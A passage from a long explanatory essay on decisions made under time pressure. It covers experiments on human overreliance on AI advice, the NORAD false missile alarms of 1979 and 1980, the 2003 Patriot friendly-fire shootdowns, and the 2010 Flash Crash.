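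In the smaller experiment, 159 participants worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the timer. Surprisingly, the timer did not significantly increase average overreliance when the advice came first (51% without it and 56% with it). This seems to be because people who had worked a shift with the timer kept up their faster pace in later shifts without it.

Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learn to do the task quickly and then keep the habit, even if it makes them less accurate, but they don't settle on a cause. Practice could explain some of the speed, since people are likely to be slowest on their first shift, and no group in this experiment worked all four shifts without a timer. If the habit is real, reviewers who are rushed through a busy week might keep rushing in the quiet week that follows. Experiments like Rosbach's, in which the same people work with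 and without a clock, would also underestimate the effect of time pressure.

### Why studies disagree about reliance

Several earlier experiments also found that hurried people rely more on machines. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. An earlier paper by Rice and others, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), also found more dependence under time pressure.

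But a 2022 study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found that people relied on a machine less when time was short. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search an X-ray of luggage.

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) offers a possible explanation for the conflict. The study separated the time people had to study a problem before answering from the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of shortening the first period depended on the task. But people with more time to reconsider were more likely to follow the AI, so hurrying them at that stage reduced their reliance on it.

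Time pressure may make people stick with the answer they already have. Someone who sees the advice first starts with the machine's answer and needs time to find a reason to reject it, while someone who has already answered needs time to find a reason to switch. This would explain why the timer in Swaroop's experiment raised overreliance mainly when the advice came first. It also fits the results for Rosbach's pathologists, who had given their own answers two weeks before they saw the AI's.

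The kind of advice probably matters too. A box drawn around a suspicious object takes only a glance to understand, but reading a paragraph of explanation may use up much of the available time. People also need the machine less when they can easily check the answer themselves. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, found that relying on an aid under pressure helped less when targets were easy to find.

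People can also ask a machine for help without accepting its answer. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions in a simulated strike-planning task and increased the time pressure towards the end. Under the added pressure, participants called on the automation significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

An experiment with a language model fits the pattern less neatly. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than guessing. Everyone answered first, then saw an AI's verdict, which was wrong half the time, and could change their answer. One group also read ChatGPT's explanation of the verdict. The researchers had told ChatGPT which verdict to explain, so its explanations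 supported wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

In some rounds, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. In the group with ChatGPT's explanations, the time limit made people less likely to switch from a wrong answer when the AI was right, and also less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. They seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. If the time limit had simply made them stick with their first answers, they would have kept more of the right ones.

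Without a time limit, participants spent about 30 seconds on each review. With a 30-second limit, they spent only 20. One participant recalled that in the timed cases "I ended up relying on the AI's decision". So a deadline may do harm even when it gives people as much time as they would normally use, just because they can see the time running out.

### Whether extra time helps

If people follow bad advice because they are rushed, giving them more time should help. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether more time reduces anchoring, the tendency for people's judgment to be pulled towards the first answer they see. One theory is that people start from this "anchor" and adjust away from it, but stop too soon because adjusting takes effort. Stopping early may be a reasonable compromise between accuracy and time, in which case people with more time should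 adjust further.

In the first experiment, 47 participants predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and hours of study, along with an AI's prediction. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had replaced a correct AI prediction with its opposite. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and couldn't move on early.

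People rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds, and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about a tenth of the time however long they had, so the extra time didn't just make them disagree more often. The size of the benefit from the extra 15 seconds is very uncertain, though, with a confidence interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

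Rastogi and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of time among cases. They proposed spending as long as possible on cases where the AI has low confidence and as little as possible on the rest. They proved that this is optimal if extra time improves accuracy on the low-confidence cases but not on the others. Extra time can fail to help on the others if people use it to talk themselves out of correct advice.

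A second experiment, with 479 people, tested the idea. Participants had 25 seconds for cases where the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for cases where it had high confidence, an average of 17.5 seconds if the two kinds were equally common. Some also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. The figures below show how often people were right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, which were the cases the plan was meant to improve.

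| Group | Time on these cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| Advice, equal time for every case | about 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| Advice, more time for low-confidence cases | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

The extra seconds barely helped unless people also saw a label marking the AI as unsure. No group saw the label without also getting the extra time, so the label alone may have produced the improvement. Time pressure can't explain why even the best of the three groups with advice did much worse than people who had the same 25 seconds and no advice.

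The plan did not raise overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in every group. One problem was that people who got more time only for the AI's least confident predictions, without knowing why, also agreed with it less when it was confident. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long pauses made the AI look worse than it was.

Financial penalties can also make people take longer without making them more accurate. In the rounds of Haduong and Smith's experiment where participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, they spent 40% longer on their first answers, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra time doesn't help much if people can't tell a fake review from a real one.

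### Answering first

Asking people to answer before they see the advice addresses anchoring more directly, because they start without an anchor. Sánchez proposed something similar for doctors. Swaroop's results offer some support. Under time pressure, people who answered first accepted 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% for people who saw the advice first. Rieger and Manzey also found that time pressure hurt luggage screeners' performance when the advice came before their own inspection, but not when it came afterwards.

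However, answering before seeing the advice takes longer. Under the timer, it took people 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 when they saw the advice first. The scores, 0.76 and 0.74, were not significantly different. At those rates, someone could treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes by answering first, or about 29 by seeing the advice first. Multiplying by the scores gives total scores of about 17 and 22. If untreated patients get worse, seeing the advice first could be better for patients overall, despite the extra errors.

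Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressed because of the number of specimens waiting. A countdown on a screen doesn't show how taking longer over one case delays the others. If incoming cases fill 90% of a reviewer's available time (a review load of 0.9), taking a third longer over each would raise the load to 1.2, and cases would start to pile up.

Organisations could save time by requiring only the people it helps most to answer before seeing the AI's advice. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who overrelied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half as well. On hard puzzles under the timer, these people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. People who overrelied less did about as well either way, so answering first mostly slowed them down. This analysis was exploratory, and the idea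 would need testing on new people before anyone relied on it.

Answering first doesn't guarantee independence either. Haduong and Smith's participants all gave their own answers first, and the time limit still made them worse at using the advice. Real professionals might be more careful because they have more at stake. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues acknowledge in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report on the pathology experiment, that the experts may have taken less care than they would with patients.

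The participants in these experiments also decided alone. A group might benefit more from answering before seeing the machine's answer, since its members could compare several separate opinions that the machine had not yet influenced. But they would need time to discuss their differences, and a short deadline might not leave any.

### When it is better to defer

Hurried people who defer to a machine may be making the right choice. In Swaroop's experiment, people without AI scored 0.66 when they could take their time and 0.51 with a timer. The AI scored 0.70, so someone who had to choose between their own hurried answer and the AI's should have taken the AI's.

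Most people can do something in between, which is to check the advice quickly and reject it if it looks wrong. Whether a quick check is worthwhile depends on how many good recommendations it spoils. In the symbols used earlier for the agreement rate (a for the machine's accuracy, r for wrong recommendations accepted, q for right ones rejected):

accuracy after checking = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)(1 − r)

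Suppose a machine's recommendations are right 90% of the time, and that rejecting a wrong one fixes the problem. An unhurried reviewer who accepts 40% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 2% of the correct ones will raise accuracy to 94.2%. A hurried reviewer who accepts 70% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of the correct ones will lower it to 88.5%, and so would do better to accept them all.

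The more accurate the machine, the harder it is for a quick check to help. If a machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewer must reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate of right ones for the check to help. At 99% accuracy, the ratio must exceed 99.

People sometimes reject good advice when they have time to think about it. According to Tunstall and Rice, people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure they tended to comply, and did as well as the aid or better. However, Swaroop's hurried participants scored 0.74 when they saw the advice first, compared with 0.70 for the AI, so on average they gained something by not deferring completely. The gain came from the half who overrelied less, and the other half did not score significantly better than the AI.

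The analysis so far counts every mistake equally. In the pathologists' task, overestimating the share of tumour cells is generally more dangerous than underestimating it, so a machine that is more accurate on average could still be worse to follow if most of its errors were overestimates.

People also have to know how accurate the machine is, and they can't find that out in the ten seconds before a deadline. They can test it beforehand and decide then when to defer to it. That would make the policy an informed decision even if the individual decisions under it are not. However, the test cases have to be like the ones people will face in the real work. Rastogi's participants heard that their AI was 85% accurate, and it was on the 15 practice cases, but the predictions they saw afterward were right only 58% of the time.

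## Missile warnings: the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The pathologists in Rosbach's experiment had ten seconds to answer, and their answers could not hurt anyone. Officers who watch for nuclear missiles have a few minutes to judge whether an attack is real, and their decision could lead to millions of deaths. In 1979 and 1980, American warning displays showed several Soviet attacks that were not happening, and the officers judged all of them to be false alarms. In the Iraq war of 2003, US Army crews with Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. They had about a minute to decide in the first case.

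### How a warning reached the president

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, collected satellite and radar data in its bunker under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. It sent its analysis to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup centre, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alarms of June 1980 and reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that a Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine could have arrived much sooner and destroyed many of the radars and command posts. The president would have had only part of that time to decide, from three to seven minutes according to an account in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's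 introduction to a collection of declassified records.

The officers assessed warnings in up to three telephone conferences:

- In a missile display conference, duty officers at the four command posts compared what they were seeing.
- In a threat assessment conference, more senior officers joined them and began protecting bombers and command aircraft.
- In a missile attack conference, the president joined. By October 1980 nobody had ever called one.

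Duty officers had a lot of practice with warnings that came to nothing. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 missile display conferences about possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, when there was about one every two and a half days. There were also 3,703 routine conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, lists only five threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Hart and Goldwater list four, because they don't include 6 June 1980.

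### Two alarms in 1979

The first of the five, on 3 October 1979, began when a radar on the West Coast detected a falling rocket body and signaled a missile launch from a submarine. At four in the morning the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. Odom described the call the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in the system, and he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

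The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but decided not to because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom noted that the White House could have connected the president instantly, but the president "would have had only the uncertain data", which were no basis for a confident decision. A faster telephone system would have given him more of the available time, but it would not have helped him determine whether the missile was real.

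On 9 November 1979, a simulated mass attack from a test got into NORAD's live system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum that accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that could not have happened in a real attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected none. The satellites hadn't detected any launches either.

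A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. If eight is right, the officers took longer to reach a formal assessment than the president might have had to order retaliation.

By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, without the president on board. Brown assured Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, but Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within days of the event, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

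The National Security Archive quotes a more alarming story that Brzezinski told Robert Gates, who later became CIA director. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but they would fit 3 June 1980 at least as well, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the screens showed 200 missiles, then 2,020.

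### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

The table combines Hart and Goldwater's account with the one that Brown gave Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later, and soon 200. SAC calls NORAD, which sees nothing. |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. |
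| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars. |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles. Its duty officer calls a missile display conference. |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference. |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
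| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its officers never saw the false attack. They also could not see what their equipment was sending to the other command posts.

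The same fault had put 2,020 missiles on SAC's display for six seconds on 28 May, too briefly for anyone to act. After 3 June, engineers installed software to catch it. But on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles and the crews started their engines again. This time the Pentagon called a conference within two minutes, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes.

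According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes on 3 June that the warning data were wrong. Yet the conferences and alerts went on for more than half an hour, by which time real missiles would have landed. The duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the standard procedure for such a conference included preparing the Pacific command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

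### What a second source is worth

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers rejected the June warnings because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and the apparent attack differed from one command post to another.

The first reason depended on a decision engineers had made years earlier to send data from the satellites, and from the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles, directly to all four command posts as well as through NORAD's computers. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's warning with data that hadn't passed through the faulty chip. The northern radars reported only through NORAD, so SAC couldn't use them to check the warning of 2,020 missiles, but it could see that the satellites hadn't detected any launches. A second officer looking at the same false display would have helped much less,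 as Skitka's study of co-pilots showed.

The value of such a check follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of an attack after the check = odds before × P(sensors show nothing, if there is an attack) / P(sensors show nothing, if there is no attack)

NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that equipment failures produced false information two or three times a year. Suppose two false attacks a year appear on a display, and the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million. The odds that an attack on the display is real are then about 1 to 5,500. Now suppose separate sensors would miss a real attack one time in a hundred, and normally show nothing when there isn't one. If those sensors show nothing, the odds fall to about 1 to 550,000.

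The same display is more likely to indicate a real attack during a crisis. In an invented example where the chance of an attack that day is one in a thousand, a warning has about a 15% chance of being real before anyone checks the sensors. If the sensors show nothing, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A second source therefore matters most when leaders already expect war, provided it is independent of the first. If the sensor data had passed through the same faulty chip, SAC would have learned very little from checking it.

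After June, the Pentagon made this check a rule. According to Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a Joint Staff paper, SAC would no longer prepare its forces until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it. Waiting is risky because bombers on the ground have only a few minutes to escape a real attack. Hart and Goldwater thought SAC had been right to start the engines early, since this did not commit anyone to an attack.

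Brzezinski (1980) sent the defense secretary a White House fact sheet describing a secure telephone connection that would link the command posts until a review of the whole warning system was finished. If a display showed an attack, officers could immediately ask each other about it.

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater were firm that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to launching a nuclear war. GAO (1985) took a darker view in later testimony to Congress, saying that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments may partly concern different things, since starting bomber engines on 3 June was a premature reaction but still many steps away from an attack.

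The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argued that the same faults could have been far more dangerous during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The Soviet Union did launch four missiles from submarines in a training exercise in March 1980, and one appeared to be heading towards the United States. If the chip had failed during that exercise, sensor data would have supported part of the false warning.

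Officers can also be too skeptical of warnings. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that came after a burst of stray data, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real attack warning. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" in how officials handled the alarms. An officer who had seen dozens of false warnings would have good reason to doubt the next one but would still need to check it.

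Stanislav Petrov had less information to check a warning against. On 26 September 1983 he was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker when new satellites signalled one American missile launch and then four more. He reported the warnings as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhausts.

Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. He said that he distrusted the new system, that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. But the radars could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, so they would have shown nothing in the first minutes even if the launches were real. He also said he was far from certain. His job was to report the warning, and people above him would have decided whether to retaliate,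 so no one can know what would have happened if he had reported it as real.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. A US Army Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry, the crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The crew sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) radio query and got no answer. They fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

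The computer had classified the aircraft by its speed, height and angle of descent, among other things. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A Tornado descending to land met these criteria. The board thought they should have been narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

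FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although it seemed to the aircraft's crew to be working. The Patriot battery was also operating "autonomously", without its normal links to headquarters, because its communications equipment had not arrived. A better picture of the surrounding airspace might have shown the battery's crew that the object was one of two British aircraft flying home.

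The board put the crew's time to decide at about one minute. The Cove gives three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, which presumably includes the missile's flight and possibly the time before the crew began considering whether to fire. A press report in the AI Incident Database also gives a figure of one minute, but there it means that the aircraft was one minute's flying time from the battery when the missile hit it.

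The Patriot crew had a second source in the IFF (identification friend or foe) system, but an aircraft that didn't answer looked like an enemy, so a broken transponder made a friendly aircraft a target. This was more dangerous than a sensor failure at NORAD, which would have falsely reassured officers because sensors that showed nothing were evidence against an attack.

How much the crew should have read into the lack of an answer depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. Suppose friendly aircraft outnumber real anti-radiation missiles by 1,000 to 1 among the objects that meet the computer's criteria, and one friendly IFF in a hundred is broken. Then friendly aircraft still outnumber missiles by 10 to 1 among the objects that don't answer. The crew had no such figures, and if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them.

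US investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed their rules. Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that the rules were among the causes because they were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The board also found that the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. The NORAD officers, by contrast, dealt with false alarms every week.

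### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to an aircraft carrier. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes this loss and another as cases in which Patriot systems identified friendly planes as enemy missiles. In a third incident, an American jet fired on a Patriot radar.

The second shootdown involved less human judgment than the first. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former Army Ranger Paul Scharre, the crew's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order once the launchers were ready. The crew that shot down the Tornado had been in the loop, since the system waited for them to fire. In this case the people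 were on the loop, and they don't seem to have realised that making the launchers ready would be enough to make the battery fire.

A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties. With around 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

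John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had drilled crews in routines instead of teaching them when the system was likely to be wrong. Crews learned to react quickly and to trust the system without question. This looks like automation bias, but their training also encouraged it. Hawley concluded that a person at the controls provides little protection unless they have the expertise to challenge the system's output.

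### Virilio's argument

The French theorist Paul Virilio had predicted something like this in *Speed and Politics* (1977). He argued that as weapons become faster, the time for political decisions shrinks from days to hours to minutes. He expected that once leaders had less than about a minute of warning, they would have no time to reflect, and automatic systems would make the decision to go to war. He saw arms-control agreements partly as attempts to preserve time for human decisions.

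The officers of November 1979 noticed within the first minute that something was wrong, so a minute is not always too short. The Patriot crew had about as long and fired. The officers at SAC and the Pentagon had direct data from working sensors, whereas the Patriot crew had an IFF query go unanswered and no proper link to headquarters. The comparison is imperfect, since the NORAD officers also had more experience of false alarms and were not about to be hit themselves. But it suggests that people's decisions depend as much on the information they have as on how much time they get.

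More time would also have helped the Patriot crew. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. A working IFF could have identified the aircraft as friendly at once. With neither the extra time nor a working IFF, the crew had to rely on the computer's initial classification.

Virilio was right that short warnings take decisions away from leaders. No president took part in any of the conferences of 1979 and 1980. But the decisions passed to duty officers, who could doubt the computer without first persuading anyone that it was wrong. The shootdown of the F/A-18 is closer to what he feared. The Army used an automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for lengthy checks, and the Patriot system then fired at a target that wasn't there.

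The Soviet Union later went further than the United States towards automation. According to the National Security Archive, its Perimeter system of the 1980s could launch a semi-automatic retaliatory strike under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker would still have had to act. The Soviet Union built it largely because it feared a first strike would kill its leaders. Such a system could also give leaders more time, because they would know that retaliation was possible even if waiting proved to be a mistake. But it would leave the final decision to a few people who couldn't consult anybody.

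### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions about nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control.

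These commitments rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own, which is well worth doing. But they concern who decides, and don't give a president more time to decide. That time depends on how long missiles take to arrive, how quickly sensors detect them, how long officers take to assess the warning, and how long an order takes to reach the launchers. A president who approved a computer's recommendation after three minutes, without knowing whether any independent sensor supported it, would still have kept the promise that Biden and Xi made.

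Their statement also covers only the decision to use the weapons. A warning system could rely heavily on AI and still leave that decision to a person. The 2022 commitment is broader because it includes the actions that inform the decision, but people would still need enough time to check what they were told.

Leaders could get more time to decide by giving up the option of launching before an attack lands. According to the Arms Control Association, the American and Russian presidents can still order retaliation before anyone has confirmed that an attack is real. The association cites a 1995 incident in which a weather rocket launched off Norway looked on Russian radar like the start of an American attack, and Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his nuclear command system.

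The argument for keeping the option to launch on warning is that a surprise attack could destroy land-based missiles in their silos, so they may have to be launched before the attacking missiles arrive. Wright, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the policy, replies that the loss of all 450 American land-based missiles would still leave about 1,050 warheads on submarines, and that an enemy deterred by 1,500 warheads would probably also be deterred by 1,050. Wright also rejects the objection that countries might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, arguing that they would have no reason to do so if their war plans no longer included launching on warning.

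Odom had reached a similar conclusion in June 1980, for different reasons. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he wanted the United States to be able to survive a large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing", rather than in the five or ten minutes NORAD could provide. But he doubted that the country's leaders and their communications would survive an attack aimed at them, and he wanted to fix that first. Submarines that can wait for days give a president more time only if someone with the authority to give the order survives and can reach them.

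## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the Knight Capital losses of 2012

Unlike the NORAD officers and Patriot crews, who had to judge each warning, stock traders stopped judging each trade years ago. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a key after seeing a price change on a screen, whereas a trading program can respond in less than a thousandth of a second. So people write the programs, set their limits and watch the results, while the programs determine when to buy and sell. The people are on the loop, because the programs keep trading unless somebody stops them.

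On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered before anyone could find out why. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that its staff spent 45 minutes trying to find.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures regulator (the CFTC) and the US stock market regulator (the SEC), traces the crash to a large sale of E-mini futures. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. A fund that owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because it makes money on them if the market falls.

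At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Europe, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. It used a program set to sell at a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of similar size, which the company made partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, had taken more than five hours.

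Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. Much of it came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell constantly and hold almost nothing for long. According to the regulators' staff, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch but ended it holding only about 200 more. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume rises from 10,000 a minute to 50,000, a program set to sell 9% of volume will raise its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if nobody wants to hold more contracts.

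Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sharp price move so that staff could check the data and look for news. These pauses gave people time to make an informed decision and were sensible for each firm, but when many firms paused at once, few buyers remained, which helped to deepen the crash.

Share indexes fell 5 to 6% in four and a half minutes, to lows 9 to 10% below the day's opening. By 2:45:28, buyers were bidding for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts at any price, under 1% of the number they had bid for that morning. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left to sell, 38 times as many as buyers were bidding for.

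At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain this "stop logic" in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*. Many investors leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and each such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. If a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, a little over half a percent, the exchange stops completing trades for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and then an auction sets a new starting price.

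The five-second pause was too short for a person to learn much, but it was long enough for new buy orders to arrive, and the E-mini's price steadied and began to rise. The stock exchanges had no such pause, and CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, told Congress that shares kept falling after the futures had stopped. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. For some sellers, the only buyers left were firms with "stub quotes", absurd placeholder prices posted only because the firms had to quote something.

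Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel these trades. According to IFM (2011), about 70% of the affected securities were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like a single share.

Much of the worst damage turned out to be reversible, but the exchanges chose the 60% cutoff for cancelling trades only after the crash. Someone who had sold a $40 share for one cent got it back, while someone who had sold one for $16.50 did not. Because there was no cutoff during the crash, anyone thinking of buying had to guess whether the purchase would stand. CME Group (2010) asked for uniform standards that traders would know beforehand.

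### The argument about the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that it was to blame. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that the E-mini had risen during part of its sale and that markets normally absorb trades of that size easily. CME Group also defended the company, calculating that it made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline and did more than half of its selling as prices rose.

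Those figures fit the regulators' account, in which 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were still unsold when prices hit their low. But a seller's share of volume understates its effect if it never buys back. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The program had sold 35,000 by 2:45, about six times what they were willing to hold. CME Group also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

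In a June 2010 survey described in the slides *The Flash Crash: The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market*, over 80% of American financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main cause of the volatility on the day of the Flash Crash.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every E-mini trade by some 15,000 accounts over four days. They classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. On the three days before the crash, these accounts made up about a third of trading volume. Their buying and selling followed price changes in a regular pattern, which did not change when prices collapsed.

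This result is evidence against the fast programs having begun to behave erratically, though the same behaviour can do more harm in a thinner market. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts, and prices fell significantly further as they did so. Aldrich and colleagues criticise studies of this kind for looking only at completed trades. Such data omit buy orders that traders withdrew before they could be filled, and those withdrawals are a large part of what needs explaining.

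Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. Normally, when the same basket of shares is cheaper in one market than in another, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second, which brings the prices together. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) offer what they call suggestive evidence that this trading broke down. In INSEAD Knowledge, they report that prices had stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares affected first also crashed first. A large seller would then have depended on the few buyers in one market.

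In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that he caused the crash, because his orders were far from the current price and they found almost no link between such orders and later price movements. They think the large sale in an unsettled market is enough to explain the crash.

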